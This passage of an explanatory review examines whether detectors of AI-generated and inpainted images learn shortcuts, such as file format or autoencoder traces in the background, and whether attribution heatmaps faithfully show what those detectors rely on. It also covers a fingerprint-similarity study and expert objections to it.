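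Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanation maps reveal a network's shortcuts by planting three in photographs of dogs and in X-rays: a hospital tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background. Adding a cue to pictures without it changed the classification to the class linked to that cue more than 85% of the time, which confirmed that the networks relied on the shortcuts. The maps, made with four methods including gradients and integrated gradients, revealed the tag and the stripes when the researchers knew what to look for, but were less effective for the blur. On pictures without the cue, the maps gave no conclusive sign that the network was faulty. Maps of sound networks could also highlight a tag that those networks did not use.

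In a study with 200 people, SmoothGrad maps did little to help participants find the shortcut, whether or not they had been warned about it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, however, that some explanation methods may be able to detect unknown shortcuts. The blur experiment was easier than the forensic problem in one respect, because the blur affected only the background rather than the whole frame, so a correct map existed.

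### Making the fake from the photograph

Matching formats and sizes one at a time works only for differences that someone has thought of. Researchers have therefore tried to build training sets in which each fake is a close copy of a real photograph, differing as little as possible apart from the generation trace. *Aligned Datasets Improve Detection of Latent Diffusion-Generated Images* (2024) does this by passing photographs through an autoencoder, the part of many generators that turns a compact code into pixels and leaves a trace of its own. The copies keep the resolution of the originals. An older detector, trained on fakes that were smaller on average than the photographs, was more likely to label an image real after it was shrunk and fake after it was enlarged. Detectors trained on the copies gave much steadier results when real images were resized.

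B-Free, the detector with the lowest ATS for JPEG, was also trained on fakes based on real photographs. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024), which introduced B-Free, includes one test on raw images, so JPEG marks can't account for a good result there.

But Chen, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Data Alignment Makes AI-Generated Image Detector Easier Generalizable*, found that neither of these training sets accounted for file format. They also found a subtler mismatch. JPEG had removed fine detail from the photographs and the autoencoder put fine detail back, so the copies had more of it than the originals. The detector SAFE caught 93% of such copies, but far fewer once they removed a small part of the highest frequencies. They concluded that SAFE was probably responding to the amount of fine detail. The removal may also have erased some of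 the genuine trace, so this experiment alone doesn't prove their conclusion.

Their remedy is to replace the copy's highest frequencies with those of the original photograph, and then to blend the two:

x_mix = r × x_real + (1 − r) × x_copy

The share r varies at random from picture to picture. The blend still counts as a fake in training, so the detector has to find a weak trace in a picture that otherwise closely matches the real one. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on real images and the accuracy on fakes. The fakes in this version of GenImage had the same JPEG quality as most of the photographs.

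| Detector | GenImage | Synthbuster | Chameleon |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE, without aligned training data | 50.3% | 46.5% | 59.2% |
| Trained on plain copies | 86.2% | 85.2% | 62.8% |
| Trained on copies with matched detail and blending | 95.5% | 94.6% | 74.3% |

SAFE is a different network, so alignment may not fully explain why it scores lower. The last two rows are a fair comparison because Chen and colleagues used the same network and settings for both. The gains of about 9 to 12 points are strong evidence that better-matched data produce better detectors. Chameleon, a collection of images from the internet, is the closest of the three to what an insurer would receive, and the best detector still misclassifies about a quarter of its images.

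### The next shortcut

Each of these corrections fixed one mismatch but left another. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?*, object that the copies contain traces of the copying process and of the generator that made them, which a detector can learn instead of anything common to all fakes. In the marketplace collection, nine of the ten most frequent product categories among the fakes are sports nutrition, and these nine make up about 27% of all the fakes. Kuturin and colleagues warn that the detector may have learned to associate protein jars with forgery, but they did not test for this. Their experiment with eight encoding histories can't reveal such an association, because changing how a file is saved doesn't remove the jar from the picture.

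Li, Yan and colleagues (2025) argue in *How Noise Benefits AI-generated Image Detection* that detectors still learn unknown shortcuts after researchers suppress the known ones. Their evidence is that one detector's training error fell to a low level within about 100 steps. Such fast learning is a reason for suspicion but weak proof, because a genuine trace could also be easy to learn.

Xu and colleagues do not train their detector, SaySee, on fakes. It uses a model that has learned to match pictures with text, and checks whether a picture lies closer to descriptions such as "an AI-generated painting of an animal" or to matching descriptions of human work. Saving the same real photographs in different sizes and formats also shifted these scores, typically by 0.91 standard deviations. SaySee therefore estimates each picture's format from its content and subtracts the expected shift. Its average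 AUC over 24 test sets was 98.2%, against 94.0% for the best existing detector. When Xu and colleagues paired formats with real and fake images in the least favourable way, SaySee scored 94.6% and the existing detectors at most 91.1%.

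## Can controlled changes to an image show which feature caused the verdict?

Researchers found all the format shortcuts by saving the same pictures in different ways and recording how the detector's score changed, rather than by using heatmaps. This method can also test other causes if researchers can change one property of a picture without changing the rest. To test several suspected causes, they can use a factorial design, in which they make each cause present or absent and record the verdict for different combinations.

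### Why a small edit changes the whole picture

Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026) used such a design on inpainting in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*. If the claimant had used an AI inpainting tool to add the dent, a good detector should respond to the dent. Nebioglu and colleagues suspected that most detectors respond mainly to the rest of the picture, which the claimant never meant to change.

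Most current inpainting tools use latent diffusion. An encoder compresses the whole photograph into a small grid of numbers, the model generates new content in the part of the grid that corresponds to the marked region, and a decoder turns the whole grid back into pixels. The encoder and decoder together form the autoencoder, which some researchers also use to make training copies of real photographs. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the encoder reduces each block of 8 × 8 pixels from 192 colour values to 4 numbers. Even if the model doesn't change the numbers for the sky, the sky in the finished picture is the decoder's reconstruction rather than what the camera recorded.

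Four numbers can record that a block is pale blue, but not the random noise in its 64 pixels. Training favours a small squared error, so without information about the noise, the decoder's best output is the average. Suppose a pixel's noise is equally likely to be +3 or −3. An output of 0 always gives a squared error of 9, while an output of +3 gives 0 half the time and 36 the other half, which averages 18. The decoder therefore learns to leave the noise out. Nebioglu and colleagues express this with the law of total variance:

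Var(x) = Var(E[x | z]) + E[Var(x | z)]

Here x is a pixel value and z is the compressed code. The first term is the variation the code predicts, which the decoder can reproduce. The second is the variation the code doesn't determine, including most sensor noise, which the decoder loses.

The argument assumes that the code contains almost nothing about the noise and that squared error dominates the training. Real autoencoders also train on other measures, so Nebioglu and colleagues checked the prediction on photographs. Passing a photograph through the autoencoder without editing it reproduced 97.3% of the change that a full edit made to the spectrum outside the marked region.

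This autoencoder trace includes grid-like peaks in the spectra of edited pictures as well as lost noise. Chen and colleagues also found that autoencoder copies of JPEG photographs contained more fine detail than the originals. The decoder evidently removes the camera's noise and adds patterns of its own.

### Separating three possible causes

Nebioglu and colleagues devised a test called Inpainting Exchange, which restores the original pixels everywhere outside the edited region. This keeps the generated content but removes the autoencoder trace from the rest of the picture. They prepared 30,000 photographs in three versions: the original, a standard edit and an edit with the original background restored. Every file went through the same JPEG encoding, so a compression shortcut can't explain any difference between the versions.

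Restoring the background also creates a seam around the edited region, so a detector could be responding to the generated content, the re-rendered background or the seam. To distinguish these possibilities, Nebioglu and colleagues made further versions of the images and gave them to Corvi2023, a detector that responds to patterns in the spectrum. The table shows the share of images in each version that Corvi2023 classified as fake.

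| Version | Generated content | Re-rendered background | Seam | Classified as fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photograph | No | No | No | 0.01 |
| Real photograph passed through the autoencoder | No | Yes | No | 0.91 |
| Standard edit | Yes | Yes | No | 0.89 |
| Standard edit with the real content put back | No | Yes | Yes | 0.88 |
| Edit with the original background restored | Yes | No | Yes | 0.11 |
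| Edit by RePaint, which works on pixels directly | Yes | No | No | 0.10 |

Replacing all the generated content with the real content lowered the detection rate by 0.01. Restoring the background lowered it by 0.78, so the detector missed 89% of these edits even though they still contained the generated content.

Testing the combinations also shows whether each feature is enough by itself, which removing one at a time can leave unclear. If the content and the background had each been enough for the verdict, removing either one would have changed nothing, as with the ripple and the JPEG seams in the earlier example. Here the generated content was rarely enough and hardly ever necessary. The re-rendered background was enough by itself in 91% of photographs, and without it the rate never rose above 11%.

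Three causes can combine in eight ways, but the table covers only six. The missing two are a real photograph with only a seam and an edit with all three causes. RePaint is also a different generator, so its pictures differ from the others in more than the background. The main conclusion still holds, because the background has the largest effect in every available comparison. When Nebioglu and colleagues blended the seam in seven ways, accuracy on edits with a restored background stayed between 53% and 62%.

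### The same test on other detectors

Two commercial services, Hive Moderation and Sightengine, classified 91.4% and 92.6% of pictures correctly when the fakes were standard edits. With the original backgrounds restored, accuracy fell to 54.8% and 55.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The services still rarely labelled real pictures as fake, but they caught only 10% and 12% of the edits, so a verdict of "real" was very weak evidence that a picture was unedited. Ordinary damage from blur, a bright spot or JPEG compression had much less effect, leaving Hive at 88.5% or higher and Sightengine at 69.8% or higher.

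Chen and colleagues' detector fell from 97.6% to 58.4%. Its training fakes were autoencoder copies of photographs, so it learned to respond to the autoencoder trace itself. It classified 94% of unedited photographs as fake after they had passed through an autoencoder. The insurer's own detector can't show the effect because it caught fewer than 1% of the standard edits to begin with.

B-Free, which also trained on fakes made from real photographs, is a partial exception. Its accuracy fell from 97.4% to 81.1%, and the drop depended on how much of the image the edit covered. The table gives the share of edits it detected.

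| Area of the edit | Standard edit | Original background restored |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 5% of the picture | 95% | 51% |
| Between 10% and 20% | 98% | 65% |
| Between 20% and 40% | 99.5% | 90% |
| Over 40% | 100% | 99% |

The generated region is identical in both columns, so its small size can't explain the gap in the first row. B-Free's 51% detection rate is better than chance, although Nebioglu and colleagues describe it as chance, because B-Free flags about 2% of real photographs as fake and a coin toss would flag half. B-Free therefore responds to generated content, but it relies heavily on the background when the edit is small. About half of the edits in the collection covered no more than 5% of the picture.

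People may use the background too. In a test, 153 participants recognised 63.8% of standard edits and 56.2% of edits with restored backgrounds. The difference was largest for photographs of faces, where the autoencoder can visibly alter a face that nobody edited.

### Are the test pictures too artificial?

A picture with a restored background combines a patch from a decoder with a background from a camera. Detectors may fail on it simply because it is unlike their training images, just as object recognisers fail on photographs with parts removed in deletion tests.

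Nebioglu and colleagues point out that the standard edit with its real content put back is also a hybrid with the same kind of seam, yet Corvi2023 still classified 88% of those pictures as fake. They also tested the two parts separately. Given only the edited region, Corvi2023 was 74.7% accurate on standard edits and 75.3% accurate on the restored version. Given only the background, its accuracy fell from 94.9% on standard edits to 56.1% on the restored version. A general failure on hybrids should have lowered accuracy on both parts.

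The third reply is that such hybrids are already common. Several widely used editing tools keep the original background, and Corvi2023 was right between 56.7% and 58.1% of the time on unmodified output from three of them. This shows that the test pictures are realistic, but only the other two replies explain why the detector fails.

The result also agrees with a comparison of four inpainting tools. The more a tool altered the background, the more accurate Corvi2023 was, from 54.8% for RePaint, which leaves the background unchanged, to 95.1% for Stable Diffusion 1.4. The tools also differ in other ways, so this comparison would be weak evidence without the factorial results.

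The detectors can respond to generated content. Corvi2023 was right about three times in four when it received only the edited region, so in whole pictures the large background probably outweighs the small edit. When the backgrounds were restored, a ResNet-50 trained on standard edits got 55.7% of the pictures right, and one trained on restored pictures got 71.2%. Training does little to make a network use the evidence in the edited region when an easier trace covers the whole frame.

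Nebioglu and colleagues call the use of this trace a shortcut. Unlike a JPEG mark, the trace is real evidence that the picture has been through part of an image generator, but it is not evidence about the dent. Suppose the claimant photographed a genuine dent and used an AI tool only to remove a neighbour's number plate from the background. A detector like Corvi2023 would probably classify the picture as fake, correctly detecting that an AI tool had processed the file, but the claims handler would be wrong to reject the claim on that basis.

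### One property of a fingerprint at a time

Researchers can't cleanly swap individual properties between fingerprints, because the same ridges determine a print's ridge direction, ridge spacing and the places where ridges end or fork. Guo and colleagues, who studied different fingers from one person, therefore trained separate networks on prints reduced to a single property.

Their pair of identical networks, called a twin network, turns each print into a list of 512 numbers and attributes two prints to the same person if the distance d between their lists is below a threshold. Training uses three prints at a time: a reference print a, another print p from the same person and a print n from someone else. It minimises this quantity:

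L = max(0, d(a, p) − d(a, n) + 0.2)

The result is zero once the stranger's print is at least 0.2 farther from the reference than the same person's print is.

Two prints from one session can share a sensor, a background or hand pressure, and a network could match those instead of the ridges. Guo and colleagues therefore took a and p from different sessions, and took all three prints from the same data collection so that the stranger's print wouldn't stand out by its background. They pretrained the main network on 525,000 synthetic prints and then trained it on 53,315 real ones from 927 people. The tests used prints from 133 other people, 23 of them from a separate data collection.

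For the reduced-input test, Guo and colleagues converted one fingerprint collection into four kinds of map. The first kept the ridges in pure black and white, the second kept only their direction, the third only their density, and the fourth only the minutiae (the ridge endings and forks that examiners rely on). They trained a new network on each kind of map, using prints from 160 people, and ran the final test on prints from 20 others.

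The black-and-white prints worked almost as well as the originals, so brightness and background are unlikely explanations. Density maps did clearly worse than direction maps. Guo and colleagues attribute the poor result for minutiae maps to minutiae being specific to a single finger. They therefore help to recognise that finger again but are unlikely to recur on the others.

The failure of the minutiae maps is weaker evidence than the success of the direction maps, because this kind of network may handle maps of scattered points badly. A useful control would be to train the same network to recognise the same finger from minutiae maps, a task for which minutiae are known to work. Gold and Cuellar (2024), in *How Often are Fingerprints Repeated in the Population?*, also object that testing each property alone misses any effect the properties have together.

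Guo and colleagues based their claim that the important ridges lie near the centre of the print on heatmaps, because the direction maps covered the whole print and couldn't show which part mattered. They made the heatmaps by applying Grad-CAM to a contrastive score, the distance to the stranger's print minus the distance to the same person's print. The claim therefore has the usual weaknesses of heatmap evidence. A controlled test would keep only the centre of each print, or only the outer part, and compare the results.

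### Accuracy and the experts' objections

Columbia University's announcement of the study, *AI Discovers That Not Every Fingerprint Is Unique* (Evarts, 2024), reports 77% accuracy for a single pair, compared with 50% for guessing. Guo later mentioned 85% in *Automating Detective Work* (Communications of the ACM) and a range from 75% to around 90%, depending on conditions, in *AI fingerprint breakthrough could aid future forensics* (The Naked Scientists).

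The paper's best-known figure, above 99.99%, is the confidence that two prints from one person are closer on average than prints from two people. Even a small average difference can reach that level if there are enough pairs. If the system is right 77% of the time about both same-person and different-person pairs, a search through 1,000 suspects with one culprit would also flag about 230 innocent people. Guo and colleagues estimate that using two prints from each of two crime scenes could narrow such a list to about 40. They consider the system unsuitable as deciding evidence in court.

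Christophe Champod, a professor of forensic science at the University of Lausanne, disputes that there was any discovery. He says in *Could AI improve forensics by finding similarities in fingerprints?* (Duboust, 2024) that experts have known since the beginning of fingerprint identification that general patterns are correlated between a person's fingers. He also objects that the tests included no partial or distorted traces like those from crime scenes, and Guo accepts this limitation. On novelty, Guo replies in KSL's *Are fingerprints unique?* that nobody had measured the similarity so systematically or attributed it to ridge direction at the centre.

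Ridge direction largely determines the general pattern, so Champod's point is consistent with the reduced-input test. But it raises the possibility that the network mostly matches loops with loops and whorls with whorls. Guo and colleagues answer with examples of correct matches between prints of different pattern types. Such examples can show that pattern type isn't the whole explanation, but not how much it explains. Measuring that would require repeating the test using only pairs with the same pattern type.

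Arun Ross, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, told Communications of the ACM that a suitable choice of features can make anyone's prints look like a stranger's. This is a fair warning about features that someone picks by hand after looking at the prints. It applies less to a network that, on prints it didn't train on, distinguishes fingers of the same person from fingers of different people.

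Simon Cole, a criminologist at the University of California, Irvine, also quoted in the KSL story, objects that similar prints don't refute the claim that no two are exactly alike. He also doubts the finding's practical value, because police routinely record all ten fingers. Gold and Cuellar nevertheless read too much into the finding in the way Cole warns against. They conclude that prints from two fingers can be the same, although the experiment measured only whether prints were more alike than those of strangers.

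In *Bi-Encoder Contrastive Learning for Fingerprint and Iris Biometrics*, Lis and colleagues (2025) repeated the matching task with about 100,000 prints from 274 people. They again found a similarity between fingers of one person, but their networks separated the pairs less well than the best ones in the 2024 study. They suggest that fewer participants and less preliminary training may explain the difference. Two of the four researchers had also worked on the first study, so this is not an independent replication. In describing the pairs, they also mention no rule that the two prints must come from different sampling events.

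The follow-up didn't repeat the reduced-input test, and its account of the features differs from the first study's. Both teams used software that adjusts a picture until it strongly activates a chosen filter. In the deepest layers, Guo and colleagues recognised the areas where ridge direction changes rapidly, while So and colleagues recognised "minutiae-like patterns", including forks. Both descriptions could be right, because the networks differ. But they are people's impressions of synthetic pictures, and they don't show that any of these features affected a match.

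### Applying the results to one disputed picture

The inpainting experiment changed the input to a fixed detector, so its results describe that detector. The fingerprint experiment trained new networks, so its results can't show which features the original network used. To learn whether the original network used ridge direction, researchers would have to change the ridge direction in its input and measure the effect on its matches.

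In both cases, the researchers had to name the possible causes beforehand, so the results could not reveal a cause that nobody thought to vary. Each named cause can also cover several things. Restoring a background, for example, brings back sensor noise, JPEG block patterns and small details all at once. To narrow this down, Nebioglu and colleagues removed the noise from edited pictures and added artificial noise with realistic statistics. Corvi2023's accuracy fell only from 94.2% to 83.3%, compared with a fall to 55.4% when the original pixels were restored, so the amount of noise can't be the whole cause.

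The averages do allow a limited inference about single pictures. Out of every 100 standard edits, Corvi2023 classified 89 as fake, but only 11 after the background was restored. Even if all 11 were among the original 89, the other 78 fake verdicts (88%) depended on the re-rendered background. This figure holds for the experiment's mix of tools and edit sizes, and only for pictures known to be edits. The insurer does not yet know whether the picture of the car door is one.

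The averages can also hide exceptions. Replacing the generated content changed the overall rate from 0.89 to 0.88, but the content could still have decided the verdict in some photographs if similar numbers of verdicts flipped in each direction. To rule this out for the car door, the insurer would have to make the different versions of that photograph and run each through the detector. Restoring its background requires the original camera file, and a claims handler who had that file could check it for the dent directly.

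## How do attribution maps perform when tested on forensic detectors?

Anyone with a disputed picture and a working detector can make a heatmap, even without the original camera file. Papers on new detectors often include a few heatmaps as evidence that the network has learned the right thing. Kuturin and colleagues found that their own marketplace detector was recognising file formats. They object that readers of these papers can't tell an informative map from one that is bright in the same place on every picture.

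### Maps centred on the eyes and mouth

Kirui, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *An Explainable FFT-Based Spatial-Frequency Fusion Framework for Deepfake Detection*, describe a detector that correctly classified 99.61% of the face pictures in one deepfake collection. One branch of the network processes the picture and another its Fourier spectrum. To check whether the detector had learned a shortcut such as compression marks, the researchers made Grad-CAM and LIME maps of several faces. The maps were brightest around the eyes, nose, mouth and edge of the face, where face-swapping software often leaves flaws, and they took this as support for the detector.

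That conclusion doesn't follow. Compression marks cover the whole picture, including the eyes and mouth, so a detector that relied on them could produce the same maps. The pictures also show little except a face, with the eyes, nose and mouth near the middle, so a map that highlighted the centre of every picture would look equally sensible. The Grad-CAM maps came only from the branch that processes the picture, so they couldn't show what the Fourier branch contributed. Saving the same faces in several formats and comparing the scores would have tested directly whether the detector relied on compression marks.

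Aribe (2025), in *A Hybrid Deep Learning and Forensic Approach for Robust Deepfake Detection*, measured the overlap between maps and manipulated regions. Aribe compared the brightest 20% of each map with a mask of the pixels that the forger had changed, using intersection over union (IoU), the area that the two share divided by the area that at least one of them covers. A fake counted as aligned if the IoU reached 0.3 for either the Grad-CAM map or a second map made from noise, compression and frequency measurements. Of 500 correctly detected fakes, 410 (82%) were aligned.

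A central blob could do well on this test too. Suppose the blob covers the middle 20% of the picture, and the forger changed a face that contains the whole blob and fills 50% of the picture. The IoU is 20/50 = 0.4, which passes. The blob passes with any mask that contains it, unless the mask covers more than two thirds of the picture. Accepting either of two maps lowers the standard further. If each map passed 58% of the time, independently of the other, at least one would pass for 82% of the fakes. Aribe gives no figure for a central blob, so we can't conclude from the 82% that the maps depend on the detector at all.

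*Deep Learning for Deepfake Image Detection* (2026) compares Grad-CAM maps from two detectors for the same face. One map covers the upper face broadly, and the other is brightest near the eyes. Either would look convincing by itself, and the paper warns against treating such a map as a verified marker of manipulation.

### Early comparisons on deepfake video

Pino, Carman and Bestagini (2021), in *What's wrong with this video?*, compared SHAP, Grad-CAM and two kinds of attention map on detectors of face-swapped videos. They avoided deletion tests because these edit the picture, and forensic detectors are meant to notice edits. They measured how steady each map was from frame to frame, how smooth it was within a frame, and how much of it fell in the central half of the picture. Grad-CAM scored highest on all three measures, with 0.88, 0.75 and 0.87, compared with 0.45, 0.23 and 0.73 for SHAP.

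None of these measures uses the detector's score. A soft blob in the middle of every frame would score close to 1 on all three. When Pino and colleagues asked 67 people which maps they agreed with, SHAP received 31% of the choices and Grad-CAM 23%, so people's preferences didn't match the measures. Both results concern how a map looks and aren't evidence of faithfulness.

Baldassarre, Debard and colleagues (2022), in *Quantitative Metrics for Evaluating Explanations of Video DeepFake Detectors*, used a deletion test to choose among four gradient-based methods, and SmoothGrad scored best. They then made videos in which the manipulated region was known, by copying only the eyes, nose or mouth of a fake face into the real video, and measured how much of the SmoothGrad map fell on the copied part.

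This is a better design than comparing a map with the mask of an ordinary fake, because the rest of the face comes from the real video and contains no trace of the forgery. A detector that classifies such a video as fake must be responding to the copied part, the seam around it or a mismatch with the rest of the face. Baldassarre and colleagues acknowledge that a mismatch could be responsible, such as a smiling mouth below frowning eyes. They still treat the copied part as the only correct answer, because users expect an explanation to point to the visible manipulation. A map that highlighted the untouched eyes could therefore get a lower score even if it was faithful to the detector.

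The scores also depended on the detector. With SmoothGrad, more of the map fell on the copied part for a transformer than for a convolutional network. The transformer was also the better detector, with an AUC of 96.4% against 89.0%.

### Attacking the highlighted regions

In *Towards Quantitative Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods for Deepfake Detection*, Tsigos, Apostolidis and colleagues (2024) test attribution maps by adding faint noise to parts of an image instead of deleting them. Ordinary deletion tests are hard to interpret because blank or blurred patches can distort a face so badly that a detector becomes more likely to classify it as fake. Their software divides the picture into superpixels and adds noise only to the one, two or three that the map ranks highest. It tries many random noise patterns, works out which changes raise the score for "real", and repeats this until the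 classification changes or 50 rounds have passed. A map is rated better if the detector catches fewer fakes after the noise is added.

One study tested five methods on a convolutional detector, using 1,270 frames for each of four kinds of fake from FaceForensics++, a standard collection of manipulated face videos. LIME performed best in almost every comparison. For one kind of face swap, attacking LIME's top three superpixels cut the detector's accuracy from 97.8% to 24.5%. The same attack reduced accuracy to 57.1% when guided by Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM that weights the gradients differently, and to 68.6% when guided by RISE.

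LIME had an advantage, because it ranks superpixels and the test attacks superpixels. The other methods produce maps of pixels or square cells, which the software had to average over each superpixel. The test also had no control that attacked three random superpixels, so it isn't clear how much of the fall from 97.8% to 24.5% was due to the map. And an attack finds where a detector is easiest to fool, which may not be where the detector found its evidence. For example, noise on an unaltered cheek might add a sign of a real photograph without removing any sign of a fake.

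A small change to the test also changed the ranking. In an earlier test, Balachandar Gowrisankar and Vrizlynn Thing make a map to explain why the detector classified the real version of a picture as real, then attack the same places in the fake. When Tsigos and colleagues applied both tests to the same 150 frames of each kind of fake, the earlier one put SOBOL first for three of the four kinds. SOBOL blurs regions in many random combinations and measures how much of the variation in the score each region accounts for. LIME came last for DeepFakes, the kind of face swap on which it had done best in the newer test.

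Three members of the group, Tsigos, Apostolidis and Mezaris, later tried to improve the maps themselves in *Improving the Perturbation-Based Explanation of Deepfake Detectors* (2025). They first attack the whole picture with faint noise until the detector classifies it as real. LIME, SHAP, SOBOL and RISE then fill the regions they remove with pieces of this altered copy, which looks almost the same as the original, instead of with a flat colour or a blur. The table gives the detector's accuracy (lower is better) after an attack on the top three superpixels, first for the ordinary method and then for the modified one.

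| Method | DeepFakes | Face2Face | FaceSwap | NeuralTextures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 24.5% → 20.5% | 48.4% → 39.2% | 55.9% → 37.8% | 19.7% → 5.6% |
| SHAP | 45.0% → 24.9% | 63.7% → 48.2% | 54.3% → 43.0% | 34.4% → 12.9% |
| SOBOL | 49.0% → 38.3% | 51.2% → 55.5% | 57.4% → 50.6% | 31.3% → 15.2% |
| RISE | 68.6% → 61.8% | 62.2% → 78.4% | 73.4% → 83.0% | 51.3% → 32.2% |

The new filling helped in 13 of the 16 comparisons and made RISE clearly worse on two kinds of fake. But the modified methods and the test use the same kind of attack. Tsigos and colleagues reply that one attack covers the whole picture and the other only a few superpixels, so they don't overlap. That rules out reuse of the same noise, but the modified maps could still have become better at predicting where this type of attack succeeds, rather than at finding what made the detector classify the picture as fake.

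### Maps that have to beat a trivial control

Kuturin and colleagues set a stricter standard for their marketplace detector. They compared each map with trivial controls made without using the detector: random noise, a blob in the centre, and the image's edges. A method passes only if removing what it highlights changes the detector's logit more than removing what the best control highlights, by a margin unlikely to be due to chance. The random map was the best control in the deletion test.

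The first of two test sets had 200 real photographs into which an AI tool had inserted an object or painted a new region. The detector classified only 75 of these as fake, because its developers had trained it to find fully generated pictures. The second set had 60 fully generated pictures. The deletion test blurred regions in the map's order and averaged the drop in the logit over the steps. The map's advantage is this average minus the average drop for a random map of the same picture. If the map's order gives an average drop of 0.60 and random order gives 0.42, the advantage is 0.18.

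To allow for chance, Kuturin and colleagues drew 2,000 random samples from each set, allowing repeats, and recalculated the mean advantage each time. They counted a map as beating the random one if the middle 95% of these means were all above zero. They scored fifteen attribution methods, the central blob and the edge map. Of these seventeen maps, twelve beat the random map on edited pictures and eight on generated ones. In the table, the first six maps passed on both sets and the last five on neither.

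| Map | Advantage on edited pictures | Advantage on generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | +0.177 | +0.106 |
| Occlusion | +0.176 | +0.113 |
| Attention rollout | +0.159 | +0.078 |
| Region ensemble | +0.155 | +0.059 |
| SmoothGrad | +0.128 | +0.069 |
| Integrated gradients | +0.119 | +0.069 |
| LayerCAM | +0.025 | +0.015 |
| Grad-CAM | +0.006 | −0.042 |
| Grad-CAM++ | −0.002 | −0.016 |
| Central blob | +0.037 | −0.058 |
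| Edges | +0.015 | −0.037 |

The region ensemble, the team's own method, combines three maps and fits the result to superpixels. LayerCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that weights each cell by its own slope.

These are the strongest results so far for heatmaps of a forensic detector. On edited pictures, all the attribution methods passed except the three Grad-CAM variants. The central blob helps to rule out the possibility that the maps beat the random map merely because they were compact. Song and colleagues had found that removing one compact block from a bird photograph does far more damage than removing scattered pixels, but the blob is also compact, and its advantage over the random map on edited pictures was not distinguishable from zero.

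On generated pictures, the blob and Grad-CAM did reliably worse than the random map. Blurring the middle of a generated picture lowered the logit less than blurring scattered areas, which suggests the evidence wasn't concentrated on the main object.

Grad-CAM's failure matters because papers on detectors often use the method. But the failure may not extend to every detector. This one uses a transformer, and adapting Grad-CAM to a transformer involves choices, such as which layer to use, that can completely change the map. Grad-CAM was designed for convolutional networks like the insurer's ResNet-50. Even on a convolutional detector, though, Grad-CAM++ came fourth or last of five methods in the top-three attacks by Tsigos and colleagues.

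RISE and occlusion lead partly because of how the test is designed. In this study, occlusion blurs regions and records the drop in the logit, as the test does. Kuturin and colleagues acknowledge that the test favours methods that remove parts of the picture.

Attention rollout came third without this advantage, but its maps don't depend on anything the detector learned about forgery. Rollout uses only the attention weights of the large pretrained network, which the developers had left unchanged, so its maps would be the same whatever task the small network on top had been trained for. A map can therefore beat the random control just by finding regions that the pretrained network relies on heavily. For this reason, Kuturin and colleagues treat their rule as a minimum requirement and don't conclude that any of the twelve maps is faithful.

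### The same maps on another detector

An earlier version of the detector, from the team's first attempt to remove the format shortcut, gave a very different result. It classified 96 of 100 edited pictures as real, and no map beat the random one on those pictures. On 60 generated pictures, two of the thirteen measurable maps beat it. Two successes in 26 comparisons is about what chance would produce.

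The main reason is that the logit was low and nearly constant on the edited pictures, so the deletion test had little to measure. The problem is clearest with RISE, whose map has no positive values when none of its random masks produces any evidence of forgery. This happened for 96 of the 100 pictures, the same 96 that the detector had missed.

Kuturin and colleagues conclude that the ranking of attribution methods depends on the detector. Part of the difference between the results, though, is in how precisely they were measured. Attention rollout's measured advantage on the earlier detector was 0.24, higher than the 0.159 in the table, but the 95% range ran from −0.04 to 0.56. Because that range includes zero, the experiment failed to show that the maps worked, but it didn't establish that they don't work. Either way, the insurer can't assume that a ranking from someone else's detector holds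 for its own.

### Blur or average colour

The result also depended on how the software filled the removed regions. Kuturin and colleagues repeated the deletion test on the earlier detector, filling the regions with the average colour instead of a blur. Their three superpixel methods, which had all done worse than the random map with blur, by 0.76 to 1.06, now all did better than it, by 0.78 to 2.36.

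This reversal is too uncertain to count as a finding, because none of the advantages was distinguishable from zero and a few pictures produced most of the gain. The method with the largest gain beat the random map on only 53 of 120 pictures. The central blob also changed from −0.76 to +1.41, although it contains no information about the detector. The reversal may therefore reflect how the detector reacts to large patches of flat colour more than anything the superpixel maps found.

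The team didn't repeat this check on the final detector, so all the successes in the table come from tests that filled the removed regions with blur. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, lists three choices that can affect such tests: the filling, the size of the removed regions, and whether the software tracks the score of the predicted class or the correct one.

### Why overlap with the edit is a poor test

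For the edited pictures, Kuturin and colleagues also had masks of the regions the AI tool was supposed to change, so they could measure localisation as well as faithfulness. The pointing game counts how often a map's brightest point falls inside the mask. Pixel average precision ranks all the pixels by brightness and is higher when the edited ones come first, with 1 as a perfect score. The table compares both measures with the advantage in the deletion test.

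| Map | Deletion test | Pixel average precision | Brightest point inside the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edges | +0.015 | 0.380 | 65.0% |
| Occlusion | +0.176 | 0.256 | 60.5% |
| Central blob | +0.037 | 0.462 | 56.0% |
| Region ensemble | +0.155 | 0.466 | 44.0% |
| Pooling decomposition | +0.045 | 0.138 | 24.0% |
| Random | 0 | 0.170 | 7.5% |

The edge map, one of two controls, scored 0.650 in the pointing game, higher than every attribution method that could be scored on all 200 pictures. RISE scored 0.800, but only five of its maps had any positive values, so that figure means little. On pixel average precision, the other control, the central blob, was level with the best attribution method. Both controls do well because people and tools tend to place edits near the middle of a picture, on objects with clear outlines. The blob's score rose to 0.925 on the eight largest edits, where the region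 ensemble scored 0.743. On the 58 small edits, where the centre is a poorer guess, the ensemble scored 0.336 and the blob 0.290.

Good localisation and success in the deletion test did not go together. The central blob overlapped well with the edits but failed the deletion test. Pooling decomposition, which divides credit among the patches the network combines in its last pooling step, passed the deletion test on both sets of pictures but overlapped with the edits less than random noise did.

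A faithful map can miss the edit because the detector may be responding to something else. In the inpainting experiment by Nebioglu and colleagues, for example, Corvi2023 responded mainly to the re-rendered background. Suppose the claimant painted the dent with an inpainting tool, the dent fills 5% of the picture, and the insurer's detector responds equally to the decoder's trace in every part of the frame. A faithful map would be equally bright everywhere, with 5% of its brightness on the dent. A map with all its brightness on the dent would get a perfect localisation score, although the dent contributed only 5% of the evidence.

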